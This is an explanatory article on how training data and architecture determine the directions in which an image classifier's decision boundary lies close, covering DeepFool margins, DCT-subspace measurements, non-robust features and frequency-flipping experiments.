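# How training data and architecture set the directions in which a neural network's decision boundary lies close

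## What does it mean for a decision boundary to be near in one direction and far in another?

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) computed a barely visible change that turned the label of one photograph from "whale" to "turtle". A far larger change of another kind, such as random speckle, often leaves the label unchanged. How far an image lies from a change of label therefore depends on the direction in which the image changes.

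The training data partly explain why the boundary is nearer in some directions than in others, since the label a network assigns tends to depend on the patterns that distinguish the classes. Small shifts of the training images can change how far away the boundary is in each direction, sometimes drastically. The network's design also contributes by making some patterns easier to learn than others, even before training begins.

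A network receives an image as a list of D numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so the image is a point in D-dimensional space. D is 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 150,528 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes, usually at 224 by 224 pixels). A direction in this space is a pattern, and moving along it means adding more of that pattern to the image.

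The network passes the numbers through a series of layers. The last layer returns one score per class, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. The designer fixes the architecture, which is the arrangement of the layers, before training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the layers. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small filter at every position. Many also contain pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one and so lose fine detail. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) reports that pooling is a major source of an architecture's directional inductive bias, its tendency to learn class differences more easily along some directions than along others.

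Let fₖ(x) be the logit of class k at input x. The decision boundary between classes k and l is the set of inputs where fₖ(x) = fₗ(x) and no third class has a higher logit. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually a small one, computed to move the image across the boundary.

When changes to an input x are restricted to a subspace V (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional set of directions), the minimal perturbation is the shortest change δ in V for which x + δ gets a different label from x. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, used this definition to study noise. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used it to survey the boundary direction by direction. The length of the minimal perturbation is the directional margin of x in V.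 If V is the whole input space, the directional margin is the distance to the boundary. Adding directions to V cannot increase the margin, because the old perturbations remain available, so a fair comparison of margins needs subspaces of equal dimension.

A discriminative feature is a direction or pattern in the input whose value carries information about the class. A network is invariant to a direction if its margin along that direction is very large, though in practice invariance is a matter of degree and seldom exact. Discriminative features are a property of the data and invariance is a property of the trained network, so it takes experiments to find out whether a network is invariant to the directions that carry no information about the class.

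### The linear case

For a linear classifier the directional margin has an exact formula. Suppose there are two classes and the label is the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of D weights and b a constant. The boundary is then flat and perpendicular to w. To reach it from x, a perturbation δ must satisfy

w·δ = −(w·x + b).

If δ has to lie in V, only the part of w inside V affects the left-hand side. Call that part Pw, the projection of w onto V. The product of Pw and δ can be no larger than the product of their lengths, and it reaches that limit when the two are parallel. The shortest successful δ therefore runs along Pw, and its length is

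directional margin = |w·x + b| / ‖Pw‖.

When b = 0, this becomes |w·x| divided by the length of w's projection onto the subspace. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this form to calculate the margins a linear classifier would have.

For w = (12, 3, 4), which has length 13, b = 0 and the point x = (1, 2, 2), w·x = 12 + 6 + 8 = 26.

| Permitted changes | Length of w's projection | Directional margin |
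|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 13 | 2 |
| First axis only | 12 | 2.17 |
| Second axis only | 3 | 8.67 |
| Third axis only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Plane of the second and third axes | 5 | 5.2 |
| Along (0, 4, −3) | 0 | infinite |

A change along the first axis flips the label almost as efficiently as a change in the best possible direction. Along (0, 4, −3), the contributions of the second and third weights cancel, so the classifier is exactly invariant and no change of any size will flip the label.

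Only the numerator of the formula depends on the image, and it is the same for every direction, so for a linear classifier the ranking of directions by distance is the same at every image. A deep network's boundary curves, so the ranking can differ between images, and experimenters usually report the median and spread over several hundred images or more.

By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of perpendicular projections add up, so the values of 1/margin² do too. In the example, 1/2.17² + 1/5.2² = 1/2². The boundary is therefore close whenever one margin is short, even if the others are long.

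### Measuring the margin of a deep network

No such formula exists for a deep network. DeepFool, the method from the 2015 paper, gets round this by applying the linear formula over and over:

1. At the current point, compute the logits and their gradients. A gradient is the list of slopes that gives the rate at which a logit changes with each of the D inputs.
2. For each rival class, pretend that the gap between its logit and the original class's logit is linear, with the slopes just computed. The distance to that flat boundary is the size of the gap divided by the length of the difference between the two gradients.
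3. Move straight to the nearest of these flat boundaries.
4. If the label is still the original one, start again from the new point. Otherwise add up all the moves and take the length of the sum.

The moves can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2 per cent to push the point across. The search usually took fewer than three rounds on their networks. The resulting perturbations averaged two to three thousandths of the image's length for two ImageNet networks.

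The only change needed to confine DeepFool's search to a subspace V is to project each difference of gradients onto V before measuring distances and moving. Every step, and therefore the total perturbation, then lies in V. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure their margins with this version of DeepFool. They also let pixel values go outside the valid range, because they want the distance to the boundary and don't need a plausible image.

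DeepFool returns an upper estimate of the distance to the boundary. Consider a classifier on the plane whose score is 4 minus the squared length of the input, with the label given by the sign of the score. Its boundary is a circle of radius 2, so the true distance from the point (1, 0) is 1. The score there is 3 and the slope has size 2, so DeepFool's first step has length 1.5, which lands outside the circle and ends the search. The estimate is 50% larger than the true distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation.

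The same holds for every method of this type. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that different solvers can return different distances for the same image, and that each is only an upper bound on the true distance. They therefore run several solvers and keep the smallest distance for each image.

A small measured margin is therefore more reliable than a large one, because measuring it means finding a perturbation of that length that flips the label. A large measured margin, which any claim of invariance depends on, could result from a distant boundary or a poor search. The risk of a poor search is greatest where the projected gradient is close to zero, because the linear formula then divides by a very small number and gives a very large step. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that vanishingly small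 gradients made the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, much less effective at locating the boundary away from the training data.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3 per cent of the image's length, compared with 2.4 per cent for a much slower optimisation method and 12 per cent for the fast gradient sign method (at a size large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images). DeepFool and the slower method work quite differently, so their close agreement is reassuring. But both searched the whole input space, where the gradient is most informative, so their agreement is weaker evidence about searches in subspaces to which the network barely responds.

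Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack in robustness research, instead tries to flip the label within a radius ε that the user chooses beforehand. Each step moves the image in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest (the loss is the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce), then shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. The result shows only whether the attack succeeded at that radius. The length of the perturbation reveals little about the distance to the boundary, because the loss generally keeps rising beyond the boundary and PGD keeps following it. Repeating PGD at many radii would bracket the distance, but would take much more computation. The choice of radius can matter a good deal. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε on CIFAR-10, 17 defended networks moved by at least five places in a robustness ranking.

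PGD is central to adversarial training, the standard way to make a network harder to fool. At each training step, PGD shifts each image by at most ε to raise the loss, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the shifted images.

The boundary can be close to an image in many directions, not just at the tip of a thin spike. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary point to each, then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to those already found, up to fifty in all. In an ordinarily trained network, a change of length 0.25 or less (with pixel values from 0 to 1) flipped the classification of 98 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. By length 0.5, all 100 had flipped along each of the first ten. These distances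 too are upper bounds, so the real boundary may be closer but not farther. Fifty directions are still a small part of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space.

### Choosing the directions

A search like that of Paiton and colleagues tailors its directions to each image and network. This helps it find close boundaries but makes comparisons difficult, because the fifth direction for one image does not correspond to the fifth for another. Comparing datasets or networks requires a fixed set of directions.

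Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take their directions from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which breaks an image into wave patterns. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide has H × W patterns. Pattern (i, j) is the product of two cosines, one with i half-waves from top to bottom and the other with j half-waves from left to right. Pattern (0, 0) is uniform. Patterns with small i and j are coarse, or low in frequency, and they become finer as i and j increase, until they alternate at nearly every pixel. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, and any image is a weighted sum of them, so they form a basis, a new set of axes for the same space. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is similar but more complicated because its waves are complex-valued.

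The patterns sit in a grid, with the coarsest at the top left and the finest at the bottom right. A square window, K patterns wide and K high, starts in the top left corner. DeepFool measures the margin in the subspace spanned by the patterns inside the window. The window then slides T places down the diagonal for each new measurement until it reaches the finest patterns. This gives a single curve of margin against frequency. The settings below count each pattern once per colour channel.

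| Dataset | Input dimensions | Window | Step T | Dimensions per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 8 × 8 | 1 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 × 8 | 2 | 192 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 16 × 16 | 16 | 768 |

The dimensions follow the paper's description of full square blocks, although its printed formula lists only the patterns on the diagonal. The diagonal leaves out patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other, so the researchers also measured windows across the whole grid and found a similar trend from low to high frequency.

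The choice of basis matters. A fixed set of perpendicular directions chosen at random would not work, as a short calculation shows.

Take any fixed direction, for instance w scaled to length 1, and a random subspace of S dimensions out of D. In any set of perpendicular axes, the squares of the D coordinates of that direction add up to 1. Random axes favour no coordinate, so each square averages 1/D, and the S squares that belong to the subspace add up to about S/D. The projection therefore has a length of about √(S/D). Put into the linear formula, this gives a margin of about √(D/S) times the full distance to the boundary, and it gives the same answer for every random subspace of that size. (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print √(S/D) as the order of the margin itself; that is the captured fraction, and the margin grows with its inverse.)

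For the block sizes in the table, the predicted margins are 3.5 times the full distance on MNIST, 4 times on CIFAR-10 and 14 times on ImageNet. For a single random direction on ImageNet, the factor is √150,528, or about 388, which is why random noise has so little effect on a network that a chosen perturbation easily fools.

Fawzi and colleagues proved the √(D/S) rule for linear classifiers, with correction factors that approach 1 as S grows. They extended it to boundaries with small curvature, where the limit on curvature gets stricter as the subspace shrinks. They then tested the rule on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The measured margin averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even in subspaces with a hundredth of the input dimensions. Individual cases varied more, especially on MNIST, where a hundredth of the input dimensions is only about eight.

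A random basis mixes a little of every close direction into every subspace, so the differences in margin average out. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT with a random basis on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the margins were about the same size, although on MNIST the DCT had revealed large differences in the same kind of network. An uneven margin curve in the DCT basis is thus evidence that the wave patterns line up, at least roughly, with something the network uses. An even curve is harder to interpret. The network may depend on all frequencies alike, or it may depend on a few directions that each combine many wave patterns, in which case the differences would average out much as they do in a random basis.

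## Do networks build boundaries only along the features that separate the classes?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues claim that deep networks create decision boundaries only where they find features in the training data that distinguish the classes. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody has a full list of the features that separate, for example, cats from dogs. The researchers therefore started with artificial data in which only one direction carries information about the class.

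### One informative direction among a hundred

Each data point has 100 coordinates. The first has one fixed value for one class and the opposite value for the other. The remaining 99 are Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with standard deviation 1 for both classes. A random rotation then turns all the points together so that the informative direction, called u here, does not line up with any single input. Otherwise, a network that favoured particular inputs could distort the result.

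The researchers drew 10,000 training points and used them to train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The MLP had ten hidden layers of 500 units each and classified every test point correctly. The researchers measured its margins at 1,000 points and repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The table gives the median margin, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

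| Permitted changes | Dimensions | MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u | 1 | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| Anything perpendicular to u | 99 | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.9) |
| Random subspace perpendicular to u | 3 | 102.0 (30.7–229.5) | 193.0 (185.0–201.2) |
| Random subspace of the whole space | 3 | 27.90 (17.2–80.6) | 12.08 (11.6–12.6) |

The paper's formula puts the two classes at +5 and −5 along u, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 from each. The measured distance is 2.50, which fits classes whose centres are 5 apart, and the calculations below use that spacing.

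The table does not clearly support the word "only". In the three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to u, the boundary is 41 times as far away as along u, but this ratio overstates the network's invariance because the subspace has three random dimensions out of 99. By the √(D/S) rule from the previous section, even a linear classifier's margin would be almost six times as large there as in all 99 dimensions. In the full complement of u, the MLP's boundary is just five times as far away as along u, and for one point in twenty it is within 4.85, less than twice the typical distance along u. DeepFool can only overestimate these distances, so the true ones may be shorter still.

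Two points of the same class typically differ by about √198, or 14, in their 99 noise coordinates. The MLP labels both correctly, so swapping one point's noise for the other's does not change the label. A shorter change of 12.36 in the same coordinates does change it if DeepFool chooses the direction. The MLP is therefore insensitive to the noise as it occurs in the data, but it still has a boundary in the noise dimensions.

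The official summary of the conference reviews of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper contains a more cautious version of the finding, that the boundary is nearest along the discriminative directions. The experiment supports this version well.

### Why finite data rule out exact invariance

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier would have finite margins in the noise directions, and they prove it for a very simple one. Start with all weights at zero and take a single gradient step that raises y(w·x) for every training point x with label y. The weights are then the sum of all the training points, each multiplied by its label:

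w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Along u, every point contributes the same amount a, the distance from a class centre to the midpoint. With N points, the total is Na, or 25,000 in this experiment. Along a noise direction, each point contributes a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These numbers mostly cancel, but their sum still has a typical size of σ√N, or 100 here. The classifier therefore gets a small weight on every noise direction by chance.

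The linear margin formula turns this into distances, and its numerator cancels when one margin is divided by another. For a subspace V of S noise dimensions,

(margin along u / margin in V)² = σ²χ²(S) / (Na²),

where χ²(S) is a chi-squared variable, the sum of the squares of S independent standard Gaussian numbers. (This is the last line of the paper's proof, with a in place of the paper's ε. The proposition itself has a misprint that would make the ratio grow with more data.)

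For S = 3, the median of χ² is about 2.37, so the ratio of margins is about 0.006 and the predicted margin in V is about 406. For all 99 noise dimensions, the predicted margin is about 63. Logistic regression gave margins of 193 and 38, which are smaller than predicted but of the same order. They are probably smaller because long training with a logistic loss gives most weight to the points closest to the boundary, so the noise averages out over fewer points.

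The margin in the noise directions grows with √N, where N is the number of training examples, so pushing the boundary ten times farther away takes a hundred times as much data. No finite training set makes the classifier exactly invariant to those directions.

This explains why the MLP's margins are finite, but not why they are so short. In the full complement, the MLP's boundary is about a third as far away as that of logistic regression on the same kind of data. Its margins also vary far more from point to point. For logistic regression, given the chance weights on the noise, 90 per cent of the margins along u should fall between about 2.38 and 2.60, which is almost exactly the measured range. The MLP's range is seven times as wide, so its boundary must be curved, unlike that of a linear model.

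The design also favored the hypothesis, because the data had only one usable feature, varied in every other direction, and were all labeled correctly. An experiment by Nakkiran, described below, shows that wrong labels alone can change the outcome drastically.

### Do the close directions carry information about the class?

The converse claim is that if a small change in some direction flips the network's decision, that direction must be informative. If so, adversarial perturbations are made of the same patterns that the network uses to classify ordinary images.

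Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argued that image networks build boundaries only along the features that separate the classes. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images to the boundary of that class, measured how sharply the boundary curved in each direction, and averaged the results over many images. Moving images of all kinds along the most positively curved directions pushed them into the class. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer, or almost any other image, as a frog. Moving images along negatively curved directions pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had almost no effect.

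They then deleted everything from the images except their components along a chosen set of directions. When they kept relatively few of the most curved directions, the networks often classified both training and test images nearly as well as when the images were whole. The flattest directions were much less useful. Because the networks had not seen the test images before, the most curved directions must together carry real information about the class, though the experiment cannot show that each of them does.

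Curvature is an indirect guide to how close the boundary is, because a linear classifier's boundary is flat everywhere and still lies closest in one direction. But Jetley and colleagues found the same pattern when they instead took their directions from a collection of DeepFool perturbations. When they restricted DeepFool to subspaces, it found short perturbations only in the subspaces that the networks relied on for classification.

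If a network is vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify, removing those directions should reduce its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Perturbations computed for the original network then changed the label of 42 per cent of images instead of all of them, but accuracy on clean images fell from 57.75 to 48.10 per cent. The protection was also limited, because lengthening the same perturbations tenfold, to about 1.5 per cent of the image's length, changed the label of 88 per cent of images.

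### Learning from perturbations alone

A more direct test is to see whether a network can learn the classes from the perturbations and nothing else. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network give that answer.
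3. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label. A picture that is plainly a dog may now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. When the target classes were random, a network trained on it still classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent after normal training.

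The researchers also ran a harder version in which the target depended on the true class, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". The visible content of the images then predicts the label perfectly during training but gives the wrong answer on every test image, so a network that learned only from visible content would score close to zero. The trained networks scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the reduced ImageNet. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 per cent on the original version and 33.4 per cent on the harder one.

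Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that its value tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the small change to each image that lowers y·f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small change can reverse what it indicates.

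They also work out a case that makes the link to distance explicit. Suppose two classes are Gaussian, centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The classifier that fits these distributions is linear, with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, each weight is the corresponding coordinate of μ divided by that coordinate's variance.

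Suppose one coordinate has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well, because each class mean is one standard deviation from the midpoint. But the weights (mean divided by variance) are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. At the class centre (1, 0.1), w·x = 2, so the boundary is 2 away along the first coordinate and 0.2 away along the second. Two equally informative features can thus differ tenfold in how close the boundary is, and it is closer along the faint one that hardly varies within a class.

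One weakness of the random-target version is that a perturbation towards "cat" might also add faint visible cat features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy on random-target data. Most of the accuracy remains unexplained, but the harder version is better evidence because any faint features of the target class have to compete with the much stronger visible features of the true class, which point to the wrong answer.

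### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that change a network's prediction but carry no usable information about the class. Ordinary PGD aimed at a target class may add patterns typical of that class, so Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starting weights and searched for perturbations that made the first network predict the target class while the other ten still predicted the correct one.

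The method almost always fooled the attacked network, but the images it produced rarely fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then ran the harder relabelling experiment, in which each class was relabelled as the next on the list. The last two columns of the table give the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, first against their true labels and then against labels shifted by one class. A network that had learned from the visible content of its training images would do well on the shifted labels.

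| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited change per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limited length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on mislabelled pictures with Nakkiran's perturbations learned what a person would have learned from them. So the boundary can also be close in directions that carry no information about the class and are specific to one set of trained weights.

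Nakkiran's second example suggests that networks also build boundaries along other directions. Each image is all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Black and white differ by 2 in each pixel, and a simple linear classifier can tolerate a change of 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 then flipped the network's prediction on almost every test image. The total change has a length of at most 0.55, while the midpoint between black and white is about 55 away.

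A mislabelled black image differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in its noise, so the network can fit the wrong label only by making its boundary depend on directions that carry no information about the class. Stopping after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, gave a robust classifier. In the one-feature experiment every label was correct, so fitting the labels did not require the MLP to use the noise.

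Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in their original paper, and in their reply they agreed that both kinds of perturbation exist. They claimed that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability, so networks would remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account, because his perturbations did not transfer to other networks and networks learned nothing from them. In their own experiments, the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

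### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues tested which kind of perturbation an ordinary search finds by training four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights. For each successful perturbation, they divided the change in the copies' average output by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

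The next table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using their loosest cut-off for a bug, a score below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly.

| Largest change per pixel value | Images still classified correctly | Bugs among successful attacks | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
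|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At 8/255, a common setting in robustness research, nearly every perturbation changes something that the other copies also use. At the smallest size, most successful perturbations are bugs. This counts against the idea that the nearest boundary always lies along a discriminative feature, because for many images the nearest boundary seems to be an accident of training. The figures don't measure the exact share of such images, because PGD does not stop at the boundary and, at larger sizes, may end up on a shared feature even when a bug was closer.

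Further results suggest that the two kinds have different causes. Sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of bugs at the smallest size, but the average perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at a length of 0.38. Bugs were also easily undone by the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. When Crawford and colleagues applied these changes, 95 per cent of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, but 86 per cent of the non-transferring ones returned to their original class.

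The score depends on the assumption that whatever fools all the copies must come from the data. But the copies also share an architecture, which can make some directions sensitive by itself. The relabelling experiments are better evidence on this point because they test whether a pattern predicts the correct class on untouched images.

### Is a pattern that predicts the class a real feature?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that a network can learn to classify from non-robust features, but deny that this makes the features real. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered to contain only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. They trained some networks with labels in the ordinary way and others without labels, by having them match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then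 measured how much each network had learned about the classes with a simple linear classifier on top of it.

Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images, and took the lowest of the four results. Non-robust features scored 0.307 and robust ones 0.791. Perturbations also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

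This dispute is partly about what counts as a feature. If a real feature has to be useful for many purposes, the faint patterns in adversarial perturbations mostly don't qualify. The work on margins only requires a discriminative feature to succeed in classifying unmodified test images. Training without labels is unlikely to make a network pick up a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. But Li and colleagues do add that the training objective, as well as the data, affects which of the available patterns a network becomes sensitive to.

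The patterns also occur outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network that had learned from perturbations reached 59 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing and 89 per cent after normal training. Goh's caveat about leakage applies here too. When the test images were blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, the accuracy of networks that had learned from perturbations fell to only slightly above chance on most of the sets.

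Even on clean images, a pattern that is informative on average can point to the wrong class in a particular case. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet images. On 10.0 per cent of the images, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3 per cent, only the adversarially trained one was. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on that 4.3 per cent to fine patterns that pointed it to the wrong class. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8 per cent of those images correctly.

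Some of that recovery would happen anyway. Any two networks disagree on some images, and accuracy can only rise on images chosen because a network got them wrong. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misled group, but added a similar number of new ones. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misled image onto another image, the other image received the same wrong label in only 0.17 per cent of cases. Unlike the striping that got almost any image labelled "frog", this detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of its own image.

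## Does the content of the training images decide which directions are close?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested their claim on real images by altering their content. If the training data determine where the boundary is close, then moving, deleting or restoring part of that content should also move the boundary.

They first measured the margins of ordinarily trained networks in blocks of DCT patterns, from coarse to fine. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along the coarse patterns and far along the fine ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were nearly the same for all the patterns. The trend on each dataset was similar across the networks tested (two on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet), and it was almost the same at training images as at test images.

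These curves alone do not show that the data are responsible. All the networks were convolutional and trained by gradient descent, so the boundary might lie close in the coarse directions on MNIST and ImageNet because of that architecture and training method, whatever the images contain. The even curve on CIFAR-10 counts against this, but CIFAR-10 differs from the other two datasets in many ways at once.

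### Swapping coarse and fine patterns

To separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built frequency-flipped versions of all three datasets. They computed the DCT of each image, flipped the grid of coefficients vertically and horizontally, and converted the result back into pixels. In an image H pixels high and W wide, this moves the coefficient of pattern (i, j) to (H − 1 − i, W − 1 − j). For example, the coefficient for overall brightness becomes the coefficient for the finest checkerboard.

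Flipping an image twice restores the original, so flipping destroys no information. It also leaves the distance between any two images unchanged, because it only reorders their coefficients along perpendicular axes. If a learning method had no preference among directions, the flipped task would be exactly as hard as the original, and the margins would be the same but in reverse order. The researchers trained new networks on the flipped images and tested them on flipped test images.

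| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

The ImageNet row is not a fair comparison. The researchers stopped training on the flipped images after 68 of the planned 90 epochs (passes through the data) to save computing time, and the original network was a pretrained one with unknown training settings.

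On MNIST and ImageNet the margins flipped too, so the boundary was now close along the fine patterns and far away along the coarse ones. On CIFAR-10 the change was hard to see because the margins were roughly even across coarse and fine patterns, but it was obvious in adversarially trained networks.

The close directions moved with the data even though the architecture and training method stayed the same, so convolutional networks do not always put the boundary close along coarse patterns. But the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. Flipping preserves all distances, so apart from the effects of the ImageNet network's shorter training and chance variation between runs, most of the mismatch must come from the architecture or the training method.

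Flipping moves energy as well as whatever the patterns reveal about the class. Coarse patterns carry most of the energy in photographs, meaning that their coefficients are much larger than those of fine patterns. This matters because a feature's size can affect how close the boundary lies along it, even when the information is equal. The previous section's two equally informative features have class means of ±1 and ±0.1, and the best-fitting linear classifier has its boundary ten times closer along the faint one. But a classifier that takes a single gradient step from zero has weights proportional to the class means, 1 and 0.1. At the class centre (1, 0.1), w·x is 1.01, so the boundary is 1.01 away along the strong feature and 10.1 away along the faint one, which reverses the ranking.

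So the boundary could be close along coarse patterns partly because those patterns are strong. Strength cannot be the whole explanation, because coarse patterns also dominate the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the margins are nearly equal across directions.

### Deleting the fine patterns

The even curve on CIFAR-10 could mean that networks use information at all frequencies. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made a low-pass version of the dataset, keeping only the coarsest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 patterns in each colour channel. They trained networks on one version and tested them on both.

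| Network | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on original | Trained on low-pass, tested on low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

A DenseNet-121 trained without fine patterns lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original images, while one trained with them classified only 27.45 per cent of the low-pass images correctly. The task therefore barely requires fine patterns, but a network that has learned to use them depends on them heavily. The size of the effect varies considerably with the architecture. DenseNet-121's result is the most extreme of the three, and VGG-19 still classified most low-pass images correctly.

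As expected, after training on low-pass images, the boundary was far away along the fine patterns, where it had been close before. But the DenseNet-121 did not ignore these patterns completely. If it had, it would have given each original image and its low-pass copy the same label, and so scored the same on both test sets. It scored 1.16 points higher on the originals, so the fine patterns changed its label on at least 116 of the 10,000 test images.

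Further training can also move the boundary of an already trained network. When the researchers trained the ordinary DenseNet-121 for a few more epochs on low-pass images at a low learning rate, it too became invariant to fine patterns. It then classified 90.79 per cent of the original test images correctly.

### Forgetting and relearning

In a longer experiment, the researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 combined, one with only the coarsest 16 × 16 patterns and one with only the finest 16 × 16. They then removed the fine copy, trained for 30 epochs on the coarse copy alone, and put the fine copy back for another 30 epochs.

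| Stage | Accuracy on coarse images | Accuracy on fine images |
|---|---|---|
| After training on both | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| After 30 epochs on coarse images only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| After 30 more epochs on both | 86.10% | 59.11% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so the network had lost all ability to classify the fine images. At the same time, the boundary moved far away from the coarse images in the directions of the fine patterns. When the fine images returned, the boundary moved close again.

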